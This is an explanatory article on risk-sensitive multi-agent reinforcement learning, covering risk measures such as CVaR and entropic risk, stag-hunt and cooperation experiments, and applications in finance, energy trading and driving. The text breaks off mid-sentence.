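# Risk-sensitive multi-agent learning for safety in finance, energy trading and autonomous driving

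## What risk-sensitive multi-agent learning is and why it is proposed for markets, grids and traffic

Risk-sensitive multi-agent learning is a branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error alongside other learning programs, and give rare large losses more weight than a simple average would. It combines reinforcement learning with risk measures from finance and decision theory. In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, acts, receives a reward or a cost, and adjusts its behaviour to do better. A risk measure is a rule for turning a distribution of losses into one number. Researchers have proposed the combination for financial markets, electricity trading and self-driving cars.

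Standard training is risk-neutral in the sense that it optimises the average result. A trading program that earns a little almost every day and loses a fortune once in several years can have an excellent average, in which case training reinforces the behaviour that leads to the loss. Changing the objective is the obvious remedy, but it may not make serious failures rarer, and its effect on a single agent can differ from its effect on the market, grid or road network that the agent shares with others.

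### Agents, policies and Markov games

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its action in each situation. For a wind farm that sells electricity, the situation might be the hour, the forecast and the last price, and the action might be how much energy to offer. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, so each one's results depend on what the others learn, whereas a lone learner faces an environment with fixed rules.

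The standard model of this is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and Michael Littman brought into reinforcement learning in the 1990s. It has a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, transition probabilities, and a reward for each agent. Huang, Pham and Haskell (2019), in *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences*, use costs in place of rewards, which suits a subject about losses. In each round all agents observe the state $s_t$, choose their actions at the same moment, and pay a cost $c_i(s_t, a_t)$ that depends on everyone's choice. The game then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that also depend on everyone's choice. Agent $i$'s total loss is

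$$X_i = \sum_{t} \gamma^t c_i(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less.

A risk-neutral agent picks its policy to minimise $E[X_i]$, the average of that total. If no agent can lower its own average by changing its policy alone, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. The risk-sensitive version replaces the average $E$ with a risk measure $\rho_i$, so at equilibrium no agent can lower its own risk by changing its policy alone. Huang and colleagues proved that such equilibria exist under fairly general conditions when agents reapply the measure at each step. They also distinguish the risk from chance events in the environment, such as the wind dropping, from the risk created by other agents, whose choices may be random too. A single-agent model can represent this second kind of risk only as noise.

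*Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaemi, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to build a risk measure into training. The designer can put the measure in the objective, or keep the average as the objective and require the measure to stay under a limit. In practice the difference is small, since a penalty for breaking the limit makes the constraint part of the objective. The agent also needs more information than an average. Ordinary methods store only the expected future result for each situation and action. Distributional reinforcement learning stores the whole distribution of future results, so the agent can read the tail, the rare, extreme losses, directly from it.

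### Two policies and six measures

Suppose an agent chooses between two policies. Policy A gains 10 with probability 0.99 and loses 500 with probability 0.01. Policy B always gains 4. If we count gains as negative losses, A's loss $X$ is −10 or 500, and B's is always −4. A's average loss is 0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × 500 = −4.9. A risk-neutral agent therefore chooses A, because its average gain of 4.9 is higher than B's 4.

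**Variance** is the oldest measure of spread:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = E\big[(X - E[X])^2\big].$$

A's variance is about 2,575 and B's is zero. But variance counts surprising gains and surprising losses alike, so a lottery that costs 10 almost always and pays 500 once in a hundred rounds has the same variance as A. It also matters which quantity's variance is measured. In an example from Ghaemi and colleagues, rewards alternate between 20 and −20. Their long-run average is zero and has no variance, just like that of a steady stream of zeros. The two streams differ only in their variance from one period to the next.

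**Value-at-risk (VaR)** is the loss that is not exceeded with a stated probability $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \inf\{z : P(X \le z) \ge \alpha\}.$$

At the 95% level, A's VaR is −10, because its loss is −10 in 99% of cases, and B's is −4. A is therefore the safer policy by this measure. A's VaR would stay the same if its loss of 500 were 500,000. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) attribute this defect to VaR measuring the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases. They propose measuring the average loss in those cases instead.

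The answer to that is **conditional value-at-risk (CVaR)**, the mean loss in the worst share of cases, which regulators call expected shortfall:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(X)\,du.$$

For A, the worst 5% of cases consists of the 1% in which it loses 500 and another 4% in which it gains 10. The average over them is (0.01 × 500 − 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = 92. B stays at −4. Many texts, the review by Ghaemi and colleagues among them, print a shorter formula, the mean of all losses at or above VaR. That works for smooth distributions and goes wrong for lumpy ones. A never has a loss below its VaR of −10, so the short formula averages over everything and returns −4.9. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, sorted out which definitions agree and when. They also showed that expected shortfall is the same quantity as a form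 that learning algorithms find convenient:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}E[\max(X-\eta, 0)]\Big\}.$$

With $\eta = -10$ this gives −10 + 20 × 0.01 × 510, again 92. CVaR can also be read as an average under pessimistic odds. At 95% the agent may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 20, as long as the probabilities still sum to one. For A this raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 20%, and the average is 0.2 × 500 − 0.8 × 10, which is also 92.

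**Entropic risk**, or exponential cost, weighs every loss by an exponential:

$$\rho_\beta(X) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln E\big[e^{\beta X}\big], \qquad \beta > 0.$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, the rare loss contributes 0.01 × $e^5$, about 1.48, and the common gain only 0.99 × $e^{-0.1}$, about 0.90, which gives A an entropic risk of roughly 87. The agent's choice depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.0005$, A's entropic risk is −4.2, slightly better than B's −4, and the agent switches back to A.

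**Cumulative prospect theory (CPT)** comes from psychology and describes how people choose. Losses weigh more than gains, and small probabilities count for more than their size. For losses, with zero as the reference point, the CPT value is

$$\int_0^\infty w^-\big(P(u^-(X^+) > x)\big)dx - \int_0^\infty w^+\big(P(u^+(X^-) > x)\big)dx,$$

where $X^+$ is the loss part of the result and $X^-$ the gain part. The functions $u^-$ and $u^+$ say how strongly a person feels a loss or a gain, and $w^-$ and $w^+$ distort the probabilities. A common choice is $u^+(y) = y^a$, $u^-(y) = \lambda y^a$ and $w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1-p)^c)^{1/c}$. With the values that Ghaemi and colleagues use to illustrate it ($a$ = 0.65, $\lambda$ = 2.6, $c$ = 0.69), a 1% chance counts as about 4%. A then scores 1.6 and B −2.5, so the agent chooses B. CPT is not a safety standard, though. It also inflates small chances of large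 gains, and that can draw an agent towards lotteries.

A **chance constraint** requires the probability of a stated bad event to stay below a limit:

$$P(g(X) \ge 0) \le \delta.$$

Let the event be a loss of 500 or more, so $g(X) = X - 500$. Policy A passes if the limit $\delta$ is 5% and fails if it is 0.5%. As with VaR, the size of the loss beyond the threshold makes no difference.

| Measure, for losses | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
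|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −4.9 | −4 | A |
| Variance | 2,575 | 0 | B |
| 95% VaR | −10 | −4 | A |
| 95% CVaR | 92 | −4 | B |
| Entropic risk, parameter 0.01 | 87 | −4 | B |
| CPT | 1.6 | −2.5 | B |
| Probability of losing 500 | 1% | 0 | depends on the limit |

The measures also differ in how much data they need and in whether a plan they rank best today will still rank best tomorrow. Both differences affect which measure suits a given sector.

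### Ten agents with the same policy

If ten agents all use policy A, each has a 95% CVaR of 92. Their average total loss is −49 regardless of how their losses are related, but the tail of the total loss depends on that relationship.

If the bad outcomes are independent, there is about a 9.6% chance that at least one agent loses 500 in a given round and a 0.4% chance that two or more do. The 95% CVaR of the total loss is about 455. If one event triggers all ten bad outcomes at once, no agent has a bad outcome in 99% of rounds, and the group loses 5,000 in the remaining 1%. The 95% CVaR of the total loss is then 920, ten times the figure for a single agent.

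| Ten agents using A | Bad outcomes independent | Bad outcomes coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own 95% CVaR | 92 | 92 |
| Mean total loss | −49 | −49 |
| 95% VaR of the total | 410 | −100 |
| 95% CVaR of the total | 455 | 920 |

VaR wrongly rates simultaneous collapse as safer than independent losses, because the collapse happens in fewer than 5% of rounds. A group's VaR can also exceed the sum of the individual VaRs. In the independent case, ten separate VaRs of −10 sum to −100, yet the group's VaR is 410. Acerbi and Tasche make the same point about a bank that sets capital branch by branch, where each branch can look covered while the bank as a whole is not. Four properties define a coherent risk measure. The first is sub-additivity, which means that the risk of the whole never exceeds the sum of the risks of its parts. The others are that a position that can only gain carries no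 positive risk, that doubling a position doubles its risk, and that a certain extra loss adds exactly its own size. CVaR has all four properties, and the group's CVaR reaches the full sum of the individual CVaRs, 920 here, when the losses happen together.

The first row of the table matters most for systemic loss, meaning loss to the whole market, grid or road network. It is the same in both columns, so an agent that watches only its own losses cannot tell which of the two worlds it is in, however much it dislikes risk. In this example, a CVaR agent would drop A in either world, so the issue would not arise. But most real activities carry some risk that a cautious agent accepts, and the agent cannot tell from its own CVaR whether nine others have accepted the same risk.

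### The argument for weighing the tail

The case for risk-sensitive objectives in these sectors has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An agent that maximises its average result accepts rare large losses whenever the gains in between outweigh them.
2. In markets, grids and traffic, other people bear part of those losses.
3. Other learning agents change how likely the losses are and how many fall at once.
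4. So the objective itself must give the tail more weight than the average does.

A risk-neutral agent maximises the average outcome, so it accepts such losses and would prefer policy B only if the loss in policy A exceeded 590. Other people bear part of these losses. Creditors absorb what a failed trading firm cannot pay, and a collision can involve people in other vehicles.

The premise about other learners is the reason for using a multi-agent setting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) collects the arguments for it, with examples that include trading, power grids and transport. An agent trained against one set of opponents meets a different set once it is in use, and those opponents keep adapting. A simple learning rule that reliably finds the best policy for one agent can cycle endlessly when several agents use it. Feedback between agents can also be very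 fast. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in fifteen minutes, while trading volume was nearly eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to this flash crash but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues also warn that agents built on a few similar models may fail in the same way at the same time, as shown in the right-hand column of the table. How often that happens in practice needs to be studied with market simulations.

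The step to the conclusion is weaker than the premises. The premises concern harm to others and to the system, but the usual remedy applies a risk measure to the agent's own loss. Reducing that risk protects the system only if the agent suffers when the system does. Giving more weight to tail losses also may not make them rarer, because the other agents respond. In a queuing game that Huang and colleagues simulated, costs varied more when both players minimised CVaR than when both were risk-neutral, the reverse of what one expects from a single agent. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) reports the opposite result in another game, where the variance of a player's payoff fell steadily as players gave CVaR more weight. The argument is therefore a good reason to try such objectives, but not a basis for predicting their effects.

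### The objection from full pricing

An economist might object that maximizing the average works well if the reward counts all the harm. Suppose that each time policy A loses 500, it also does 200 of damage to bystanders. Including that damage in the agent's reward lowers A's average gain from 4.9 to 2.9. The agent then prefers B, which reliably gains 4, without needing a risk measure. On this view, a designer who uses CVaR is compensating for a reward function that left something out.

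In its general form, this is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed that the hypothesis is true if and only if one's preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth concerns time and requires, roughly, that going through some step first may weaken one's preferences among what follows but may not reverse them.

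Some risk-sensitive goals break only the axiom about time. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between receiving 0 and receiving 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it should choose the other amount, so that the total is always 1. A policy that depends only on the present situation cannot do this, because it has no record of the first result. Adding the running total to the state fixes the problem, and an ordinary reward then works again.

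Constraints do worse because they break the independence axiom, which says that someone who prefers B to A should still prefer B after each is mixed with the same third option. For example, a chance constraint might allow a loss of 500 with probability at most 0.5%. Policy A breaks this constraint, so B is preferred. But suppose a coin toss selects B on heads and leaves a choice between A and B on tails. Choosing A on tails gives a 0.5% chance of the loss overall, which the constraint permits, and an overall average gain of 4.45, compared with 4 for choosing B. A is now preferred, and no reward function can reproduce this reversal.

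Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a related limit on what a designer can achieve by changing the reward. Suppose a sure 5 is worth less under the original reward than an even chance of 11 or nothing, but the designer wants the agent to take the sure 5. In general, no reward given step by step can produce this caution by making large totals count for proportionally less. For discount factors of 0.5 or more, if a second reward ranks all possible histories in the same order as the first, its totals are the first totals rescaled and shifted. That rules out the standard risk-averse utility functions, including the exponential one behind entropic risk. A suitable reward can still exist if the designer knows the environment in detail, although it may produce different behaviour elsewhere. For any single fixed policy, there is also a reward that makes it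 optimal, but this helps only a designer who already knows the right policy.

These theorems do not refute the objection, because its defender can enlarge the state, reward the agent at the end, and call the result a price. CVaR nearly has that form. Once $\eta$ is fixed in the minimisation formula, the agent minimises an ordinary average in which each unit of loss beyond $\eta$ counts 20 times. Seen this way, a risk measure is a crude price schedule that is very steep in the tail. The better reply is the practical one that nobody knows the right price, and a crude, steep schedule does less damage than one that is precise but wrong.

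The first problem is harm that the price leaves out. If bankruptcy caps the agent's own loss at 200 and creditors absorb the other 300, A's average gain to the agent rises to 7.9, and a risk-neutral agent prefers A even more strongly. A's 95% CVaR is a loss of 32, so a CVaR agent still prefers B, but it too switches to A if the cap falls below 20. Weighing the tail can make up for a loss that the agent bears in part, but not for one it doesn't bear at all, and there the economist is right that only a price or a rule will help.

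The next difficulty is that agents may misjudge the chance of disaster. A beats B on average only while that chance is below 1.18%, so an agent that estimates it at 1% has almost no room for error, and in a market or on a road the true figure changes as other agents learn. An agent using 95% CVaR is more cautious and rejects A if its estimate is above 0.06%, about a twentieth of the threshold for the average. But CVaR does this by giving the estimated probability twenty times the weight, which offers no protection when the estimate is zero. If the true chance is 1%, an agent that practises A for 100 rounds has a 37% chance of never meeting the bad outcome. Judging from those rounds alone, it would choose A whether it used CVaR or the average.

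The last part of the reply is that an average describes results over many repetitions, and an agent that goes bankrupt cannot continue. Suppose an agent starts with a reserve of 100 and plays A, adding 10 after each good round. It needs 40 good rounds before it can survive a loss of 500, and the chance that the loss comes sooner is about one in three. Across a thousand such agents, the survivors' profits might make up for the failures, but a country has only one electricity grid, so it cannot offset a failure this way. A designer can include ruin in the average by modelling it as a state from which nothing more can be earned. That is full pricing again, because someone has to put a value on the loss of the grid.

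### What researchers have studied so far

Ghaemi and colleagues published the first survey of the field. They searched the Scopus database in May 2024 for papers that combine Markov games or multi-agent reinforcement learning with a risk measure, added two recent papers by hand, assessed 126 in full and kept 59. Each paper had to model at least two agents that optimise something, at least one of them with an objective that is not risk-neutral. Many of the 67 rejected papers were about a single cautious controller and used a game against an imaginary opponent as a mathematical device.

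By the review's own grouping, 33 of the 59 papers use exponential cost. Nearly all of these are theoretical, proving that an equilibrium exists under ever weaker assumptions about states and costs. Another 15, mostly applied, use CVaR. Nine of those concern energy, including bidding by wind farms, trade between microgrids and the charging of electric taxis. The remaining papers use CPT (four), other coherent measures (three), variance (two) and chance constraints (two). Until 2016 the literature used only exponential cost. The review attributes the change to the needs of particular applications and to the arrival of deep reinforcement learning, which made it possible to train agents on problems too large to solve exactly.

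*Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (2026) studies several very large populations of risk-averse agents, where each agent responds to the behaviour of whole populations rather than to individual opponents. It shows that a smoothed version of the equilibrium approaches the true one as the smoothing is reduced.

In their review, Ghaemi and colleagues' main argument for the field is that people are not risk-neutral, so a model that assumes they are will describe them wrongly. Investors do not tolerate extreme losses. Passengers in self-driving cars differ in how they trade punctuality against safety, and a faithful model should allow for those differences. This is a sound reason to study risk-sensitive agents even if they never prevent an accident. The 59 papers reviewed also include evidence about failures, nearly all of it from simulation, and the results are mixed. Several energy studies report less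 overbidding, where a seller promises more power than it can deliver, and one driving study reports safer manoeuvres. But a study of linked gas and electricity markets found the system economically more vulnerable when its operators minimised CVaR than when they were risk-neutral.

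## Laboratory games: what risk aversion does to agents that learn together

Risk aversion has made some simulated energy systems safer and at least one more fragile. It can also help or harm in games small enough to solve by hand, where the cause is easier to see. The effect depends largely on which action is the safe one. Risk aversion breaks up cooperation when an agent protects itself from its partner by withdrawing, but it can preserve cooperation when the agent protects itself by doing the work itself.

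### A stag hunt with numbers

In a stag hunt, two hunters choose at the same moment between stag and hare. It takes both of them to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, use these pay-offs:

| Agent's pay-off | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 5 | −5 |
| Agent hunts hare | 2 | 2 |

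Both agents hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Let $q$ be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of $5q - 5(1-q) = 10q - 5$, and hunting hare always yields 2, so a risk-neutral agent hunts stag when $q$ is above 0.70.

The pay-off from hare is constant, while the pay-off from stag has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 4.6 at the threshold. Any objective that penalises spread or tail risk therefore lowers the value of stag but not of hare, so the partner has to be more reliable before stag becomes the better choice.

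| Agent's objective | Stag is better when $q$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| Entropic, parameter −0.1 (risk-seeking) | 0.59 |
| Average pay-off | 0.70 |
| Average minus 0.2 standard deviations | 0.78 |
| Entropic, parameter 0.1 (risk-averse) | 0.80 |
| 95% CVaR | 0.985 |

The CVaR agent is the extreme case. If its partner plays hare in more than 1.5% of rounds, the worst 5% of stag rounds average less than 2, and it switches to hare. Learning agents occasionally try random actions to learn their effects, so two CVaR agents could give up on stag merely because of each other's experiments.

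Ganguly and colleagues prove that any degree of risk aversion raises the threshold, for a risk measure related to entropic risk that they approximate by the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Their printed formula correctly shows the threshold rising, but it divides the shift by the pay-off spread one time too many. For the third row of the table, it gives 0.71, while solving the equation gives 0.78.

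Switching to hare makes the cautious agent safer from large losses, because it never loses 5 again. But the pair now earns a total of 4 when it could have earned 10. Agents that maximise their average payoff often end up choosing hare too. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) reports that many standard algorithms settle on the safe outcome when they learn by playing against each other.

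### Optimism towards teammates

Noorani and Baras seem to have found the opposite. They trained two agents on a repeated stag hunt with an exponential criterion, and the agents learned to coordinate on the better equilibrium. The sign of the risk parameter, which determines whether the criterion is risk-averse or risk-seeking, probably explains the difference. In the table above, the risk-seeking version lowers the threshold to 0.59. Ghaemi and colleagues, who summarise the experiment in their review, do not give the sign. If the criterion was risk-seeking, both findings follow from the same calculation. If it was risk-averse, the threshold can't explain the result, and the cause would have to be the repetition or the way the agents learn.

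Optimism is an older technique for training teams, in which a learner gives bad results less weight because its teammates may still be exploring. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines optimistic value functions, connects them to risk measures, and derives algorithms that let each agent learn separately. In its experiments, these risk-seeking agents coordinated better than risk-neutral agents and agents with ad hoc forms of optimism. The experiments did not measure rare failures.

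Optimism can lower an agent's average payoff. At $q = 0.6$, the risk-seeking agent hunts stag even though stag has an average payoff of 1, compared with 2 for hare, and a loss of 5 in 40% of rounds. This choice makes sense only if the partner is also learning and responds by hunting stag more often.

Ganguly and colleagues try to keep cooperation going without changing how agents value pay-offs. Their algorithm changes how much an agent learns from each round. It keeps a running estimate $\hat p$ of how often the partner hunts stag, and multiplies every update from a stag round by

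$$\frac{1}{1+\beta\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, this factor is 0.8 when the partner is as unpredictable as possible and close to 1 when the partner is consistent, so an unpredictable partner changes the agent's policy less.

Whether this helps depends on what the agent has been earning, according to the condition in the paper's proof. If the agent's recent average is 4, a stag pay-off of 2 is a disappointment, and shrinking the disappointment favours stag. If its recent average is 1, the same pay-off is a success, and shrinking the success favours hare. So the method can prolong existing cooperation, but there is little reason to expect it to start any.

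The experiments don't show whether the method works. In the main one, agents trained for 3,000 episodes against a partner whose mix of actions changed at random at every step. The agent settled on stag with $\beta = 1$ and on hare with $\beta = -1$. An agent using PPO, a standard training method, hunted stag about 63% of the time. But if the random draws treat the two actions alike, the partner hunts stag only half the time. Stag then earns 0 on average with the pay-offs above, so sticking with it is a mistake.

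The labels are also confusing, because Ganguly and colleagues call $\beta = 1$ risk-seeking in this experiment and risk-averse in another, where agents with $\beta$ of 1 or 2 fell to about 50% cooperation under heavy partner noise. The result about thresholds doesn't depend on any of this.

### An equilibrium for cautious agents that make mistakes

In the calculations so far, the partner's behaviour was fixed. When both agents learn, each one's caution changes the problem the other faces, so it is natural to look for an equilibrium. Nash equilibria are a poor target for learning algorithms because nobody knows an efficient way to compute them in general, even for two players. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, instead propose the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, which includes two features of human behaviour,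 risk aversion and imperfect choice.

Risk aversion comes in through an imaginary adversary. The agent evaluates its policy $\pi_i$ as if the partner might play some distribution $p$ that is worse for it than the partner's real policy $\pi_{-i}$, but the adversary pays a penalty for straying from the real policy:

$$f_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = \max_p \Big\{ -E_{\pi_i,p}[R_i] - \frac{1}{\tau_i}\mathrm{KL}(p,\pi_{-i}) \Big\}.$$

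Here $R_i$ is the agent's pay-off, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ is from the real policy. The maximum is the entropic risk with parameter $\tau_i$. A small $\tau_i$ makes the agent nearly risk-neutral, and a very large one makes it plan for the worst possible partner.

In the stag hunt with $\tau = 0.1$ and a partner who hunts stag 80% of the time, the adversary acts as if the partner hunts stag only 60% of the time. With the penalty included, the value of stag falls from its average of 3 to about 2.05, barely above hare.

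The agent is averse only to its partner's randomness. If agents also dislike the randomness of their own choices, an equilibrium may not exist.

Imperfect choice, or bounded rationality, means that the agent usually picks the better action but sometimes errs, and errs more often when the actions are closer in value. Mazumdar and colleagues add a term $\epsilon_i\nu_i(\pi_i)$ to the objective that the agent minimises, which penalises policies that put nearly all their weight on one action. With the most common choice of $\nu_i$, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\text{value}/\epsilon_i}$. Without mistakes, the risk-neutral agent, comparing 3 with 2, and the cautious one, comparing 2.05 with 2, would both always hunt stag. If $\epsilon = 1$ and the agent judges the risk of each action separately, as in one of the paper's two versions, the risk-neutral agent hunts stag 73%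 of the time and the cautious one 51%.

To compute an equilibrium for these adjusted costs, the method treats the two imaginary adversaries as players, so a two-player game becomes a four-player one. Each adversary gains exactly what its agent loses, apart from the terms for imperfect choice. When the costs of an agent and its adversary are added, the pay-offs and the KL penalty cancel and only those terms remain. The condition for easy computation therefore doesn't involve the pay-offs at all. For the combinations of penalty and noise in the paper's experiments it is

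$$\epsilon_1\epsilon_2\tau_1\tau_2 \ge 1.$$

When the condition holds, the agents' average policies approach the equilibrium if every player in the enlarged game uses a no-regret rule, a simple learning rule that does about as well over time as the best fixed action in hindsight. In ordinary games, these rules guarantee only a weaker outcome, which may require players to coordinate through a shared signal and can include plainly bad actions.

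The guarantee can require strong risk aversion or nearly random play, though. In the stag hunt, two agents with $\epsilon = 1$ need $\tau = 1$, which makes an agent value stag above hare only if its partner is 99.9% reliable. Keeping $\tau$ at 0.1 requires $\epsilon = 10$. With one of the paper's noise terms, the agent then hunts stag only about 54% of the time, even with a perfectly reliable partner. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so less risk-averse or less random agents may still learn an equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

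### Matching pennies and a cliff

Mazumdar and colleagues first checked whether the computable equilibria are close to how people play. They used 13 versions of matching pennies from published laboratory experiments, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In one version, the first player's safe action pays 160 or 200 and its risky action pays 370 or 10. For each game, they found values of $\epsilon$ and $\tau$ that satisfy their condition and reproduce people's average choices to within 1%.

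This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because average play in a game with two players and two actions consists of two numbers, and the model has up to four parameters to fit them. The fit shows that the condition allows human-like behaviour, but not that the model could predict play in a new game.

In the other test, two agents crossed a 6-by-6 grid beside a cliff, gaining 1 for reaching a goal and losing 2 for falling. They moved as intended 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time when they were close together, so each was a hazard to the other. With one parameter setting, the first agent took a longer route away from the edge, and the second stayed safe by keeping out of its way and never reaching its own goal. With another setting, both reached their goals by a riskier path, and the first agent waited in a corner until the second had passed. These routes look sensible, but the paper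 doesn't report how often the agents fell, so we can't tell how much safer the cautious pair was.

### Longer games and larger ones

The original theory covers games with a fixed number of rounds. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, extend it to two-player games that go on indefinitely. They show that with enough risk aversion and imperfect choice the equilibrium is unique, and that small changes in the pay-offs move it only slightly. They also present a version of Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each situation, and prove that it converges to this equilibrium.

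The proof requires the discount factor to stay below a limit that depends on those same parameters, so the agents can't be too patient. This is a drawback for anyone worried about disasters that may lie far in the future.

Realistic problems also have too many situations for an agent to store a value for each one, so it has to estimate values from features of the situation, with some error. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* why these errors are a problem for Nash equilibria. Suppose two players earn 1 each if they both pick the first option and $\alpha$ each if they both pick the second. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, a tiny error in estimating it can switch the selected equilibrium from one option to the other. The risk-averse equilibrium shifts only in proportion to the error. Their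 algorithm uses this stability, and they prove a bound on how much agents could gain by deviating while they learn.

Gonzales and colleagues tested agents with different levels of caution on a stag hunt played on a grid, where the reward was 4 for catching a stag together, 2 for catching a hare and 0 for hunting a stag alone. The least cautious agents learned to hunt stag and earned a team return of about 60, while the most cautious settled on hare and earned about 20. When the researchers made the partner take a fixed action with some probability, the cautious agents kept most of their return and the others lost a large share of theirs. But this score is a fraction of each team's own undisturbed return, so it can make cautious teams look better even when they earn less. For example, a team that keeps all of a return of 20 earns less than one that keeps half of 60.

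The results in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks make soup together, are more favourable. Moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their return when their partner took a fixed action 30% of the time. Less cautious agents, Nash-based agents and agents with imperfect choice but no risk aversion kept less than 40%. With unfamiliar partners, imperfect choice alone did about as well as the Nash-based method, which suggests that the advantage came from risk aversion. These returns are averages over many runs, so they can't show whether the worst runs improved.

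### When the safe action is to contribute

Caution hurts agents in a stag hunt but helps them in a kitchen. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which agents share a reward, but each agent's effort reduces its own payoff. In the simplest game, both agents get 1 if at least one of them works, and an agent that works loses 0.4. Working therefore yields 0.6 for sure, while shirking yields 1 if the partner works and nothing otherwise. A risk-neutral agent shirks once the partner works more than 60% of the time.

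Here the risky action is to shirk and rely on the partner. Entropic risk with parameter 1 raises the threshold for shirking to 71%, and parameter 5 raises it to 96%. The calculation is the same as in the stag hunt, but now the safe action helps the group. A trader that can protect itself by no longer offering to buy or sell is more like the stag hunter than the cook, because its safe action doesn't help the group.

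Qu and colleagues prove two general versions of this. In a class of games where the reward depends on the sum of everyone's effort, the shared reward rises steadily with risk aversion as long as the equilibrium exists. In two-player games with a finite set of actions, enough risk aversion rules out any equilibrium in which one agent does much more of the work than the other.

They call these "free-lunch" theorems, but the benefit is limited. In their example, two robots push an object towards a target, and each incurs a penalty for its own effort. Risk-neutral robots each supply a third of the force needed to reach the target, but they would do best if each supplied two fifths. Mild caution moves them towards two fifths. Stronger caution takes them past it, and each ends up worse off because the penalty for the extra effort exceeds the gain.

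For larger problems, Qu and colleagues train each risk-averse agent alongside an adversarial version of its partner, which tries to do harm but is penalised for straying too far from the partner's real behaviour. They compared this with independent PPO, in which each agent maximises its own average reward. In a simplified Overcooked kitchen with a cost for every movement, the independent PPO agents always ended up with one cook working and the other standing by. When two agents that had learned to stand by were paired, they got little done. The risk-averse agents all learned to contribute, scored higher in training, and did as well with strangers as with their training partners.

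In a game of tag where two chasers pursue a runner, risk-averse chasers did slightly worse in training but held up much better with a new teammate or against a new runner. Risk-averse agents also coped better with new partners in a small version of the card game Hanabi.

The last test used pairs of small language models discussing school mathematics problems over three rounds. Across six pairings of different models, the share of problems that both got right rose by between 3% and 19% relative to the ordinary method, with the largest gain from 71% to 85%. All of these results are average scores. They are good evidence that risk aversion towards partners makes agents less dependent on one partner's habits. That could well prevent accidents, but the experiments didn't measure accidents or tail outcomes.

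### Agents with different degrees of caution

Most of these experiments give all agents the same attitude to risk. *Taming Equilibrium Bias in Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yingjie Fei and Ruitu Xu, 2024) shows a problem that arises when attitudes differ. Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which measures how much the agents could still have gained by deviating. With entropic risk, an agent's possible regret grows exponentially with its risk parameter, so an overall measure that doesn't correct for this mostly reflects the most risk-sensitive agents. An algorithm can then score well by finding policies that suit those agents and neglecting the others, which Fei and Xu call equilibrium bias. Their remedy, risk-balanced regret, puts the agents on a comparable scale. The result concerns what the algorithm learns to aim for and doesn't measure failures.

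Differences in caution can also affect who takes part. In *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games*, Ghaemi, Kebriaei and colleagues (2024) gave agents on a network objectives based on cumulative prospect theory. Each agent's reward depended on its own action and a weighted sum of its neighbours' actions. Agents that weighed losses more heavily were more inclined to isolate themselves.

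### Teams with a shared reward and a safety limit

Another line of work studies fully cooperative teams, whose members share one reward. RMIX (2021) had each agent choose actions by the CVaR of its learned distribution of results. DRIMA (2022) separated risk due to teammates from risk due to the environment, so that a designer could make agents optimistic about their teammates and cautious about the environment. RiskQ (2023) made sure that the actions agents choose separately combine into the team's best choice under the risk measure. All three were tested mainly on simulated battles in the video game StarCraft, scored by how often the team won.

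Agents that win more battles may still exceed a safety limit. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Yuan and colleagues train agents to maximise reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate safety cost under a threshold. A part of the program called the safety critic estimates this CVaR using distributional reinforcement learning.

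The six tasks come from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. In each, several agents control different joints of one simulated body, such as a four-legged "ant" or a two-legged walker, and try to move fast without breaking a speed limit. Liu and colleagues compared their method with four others:

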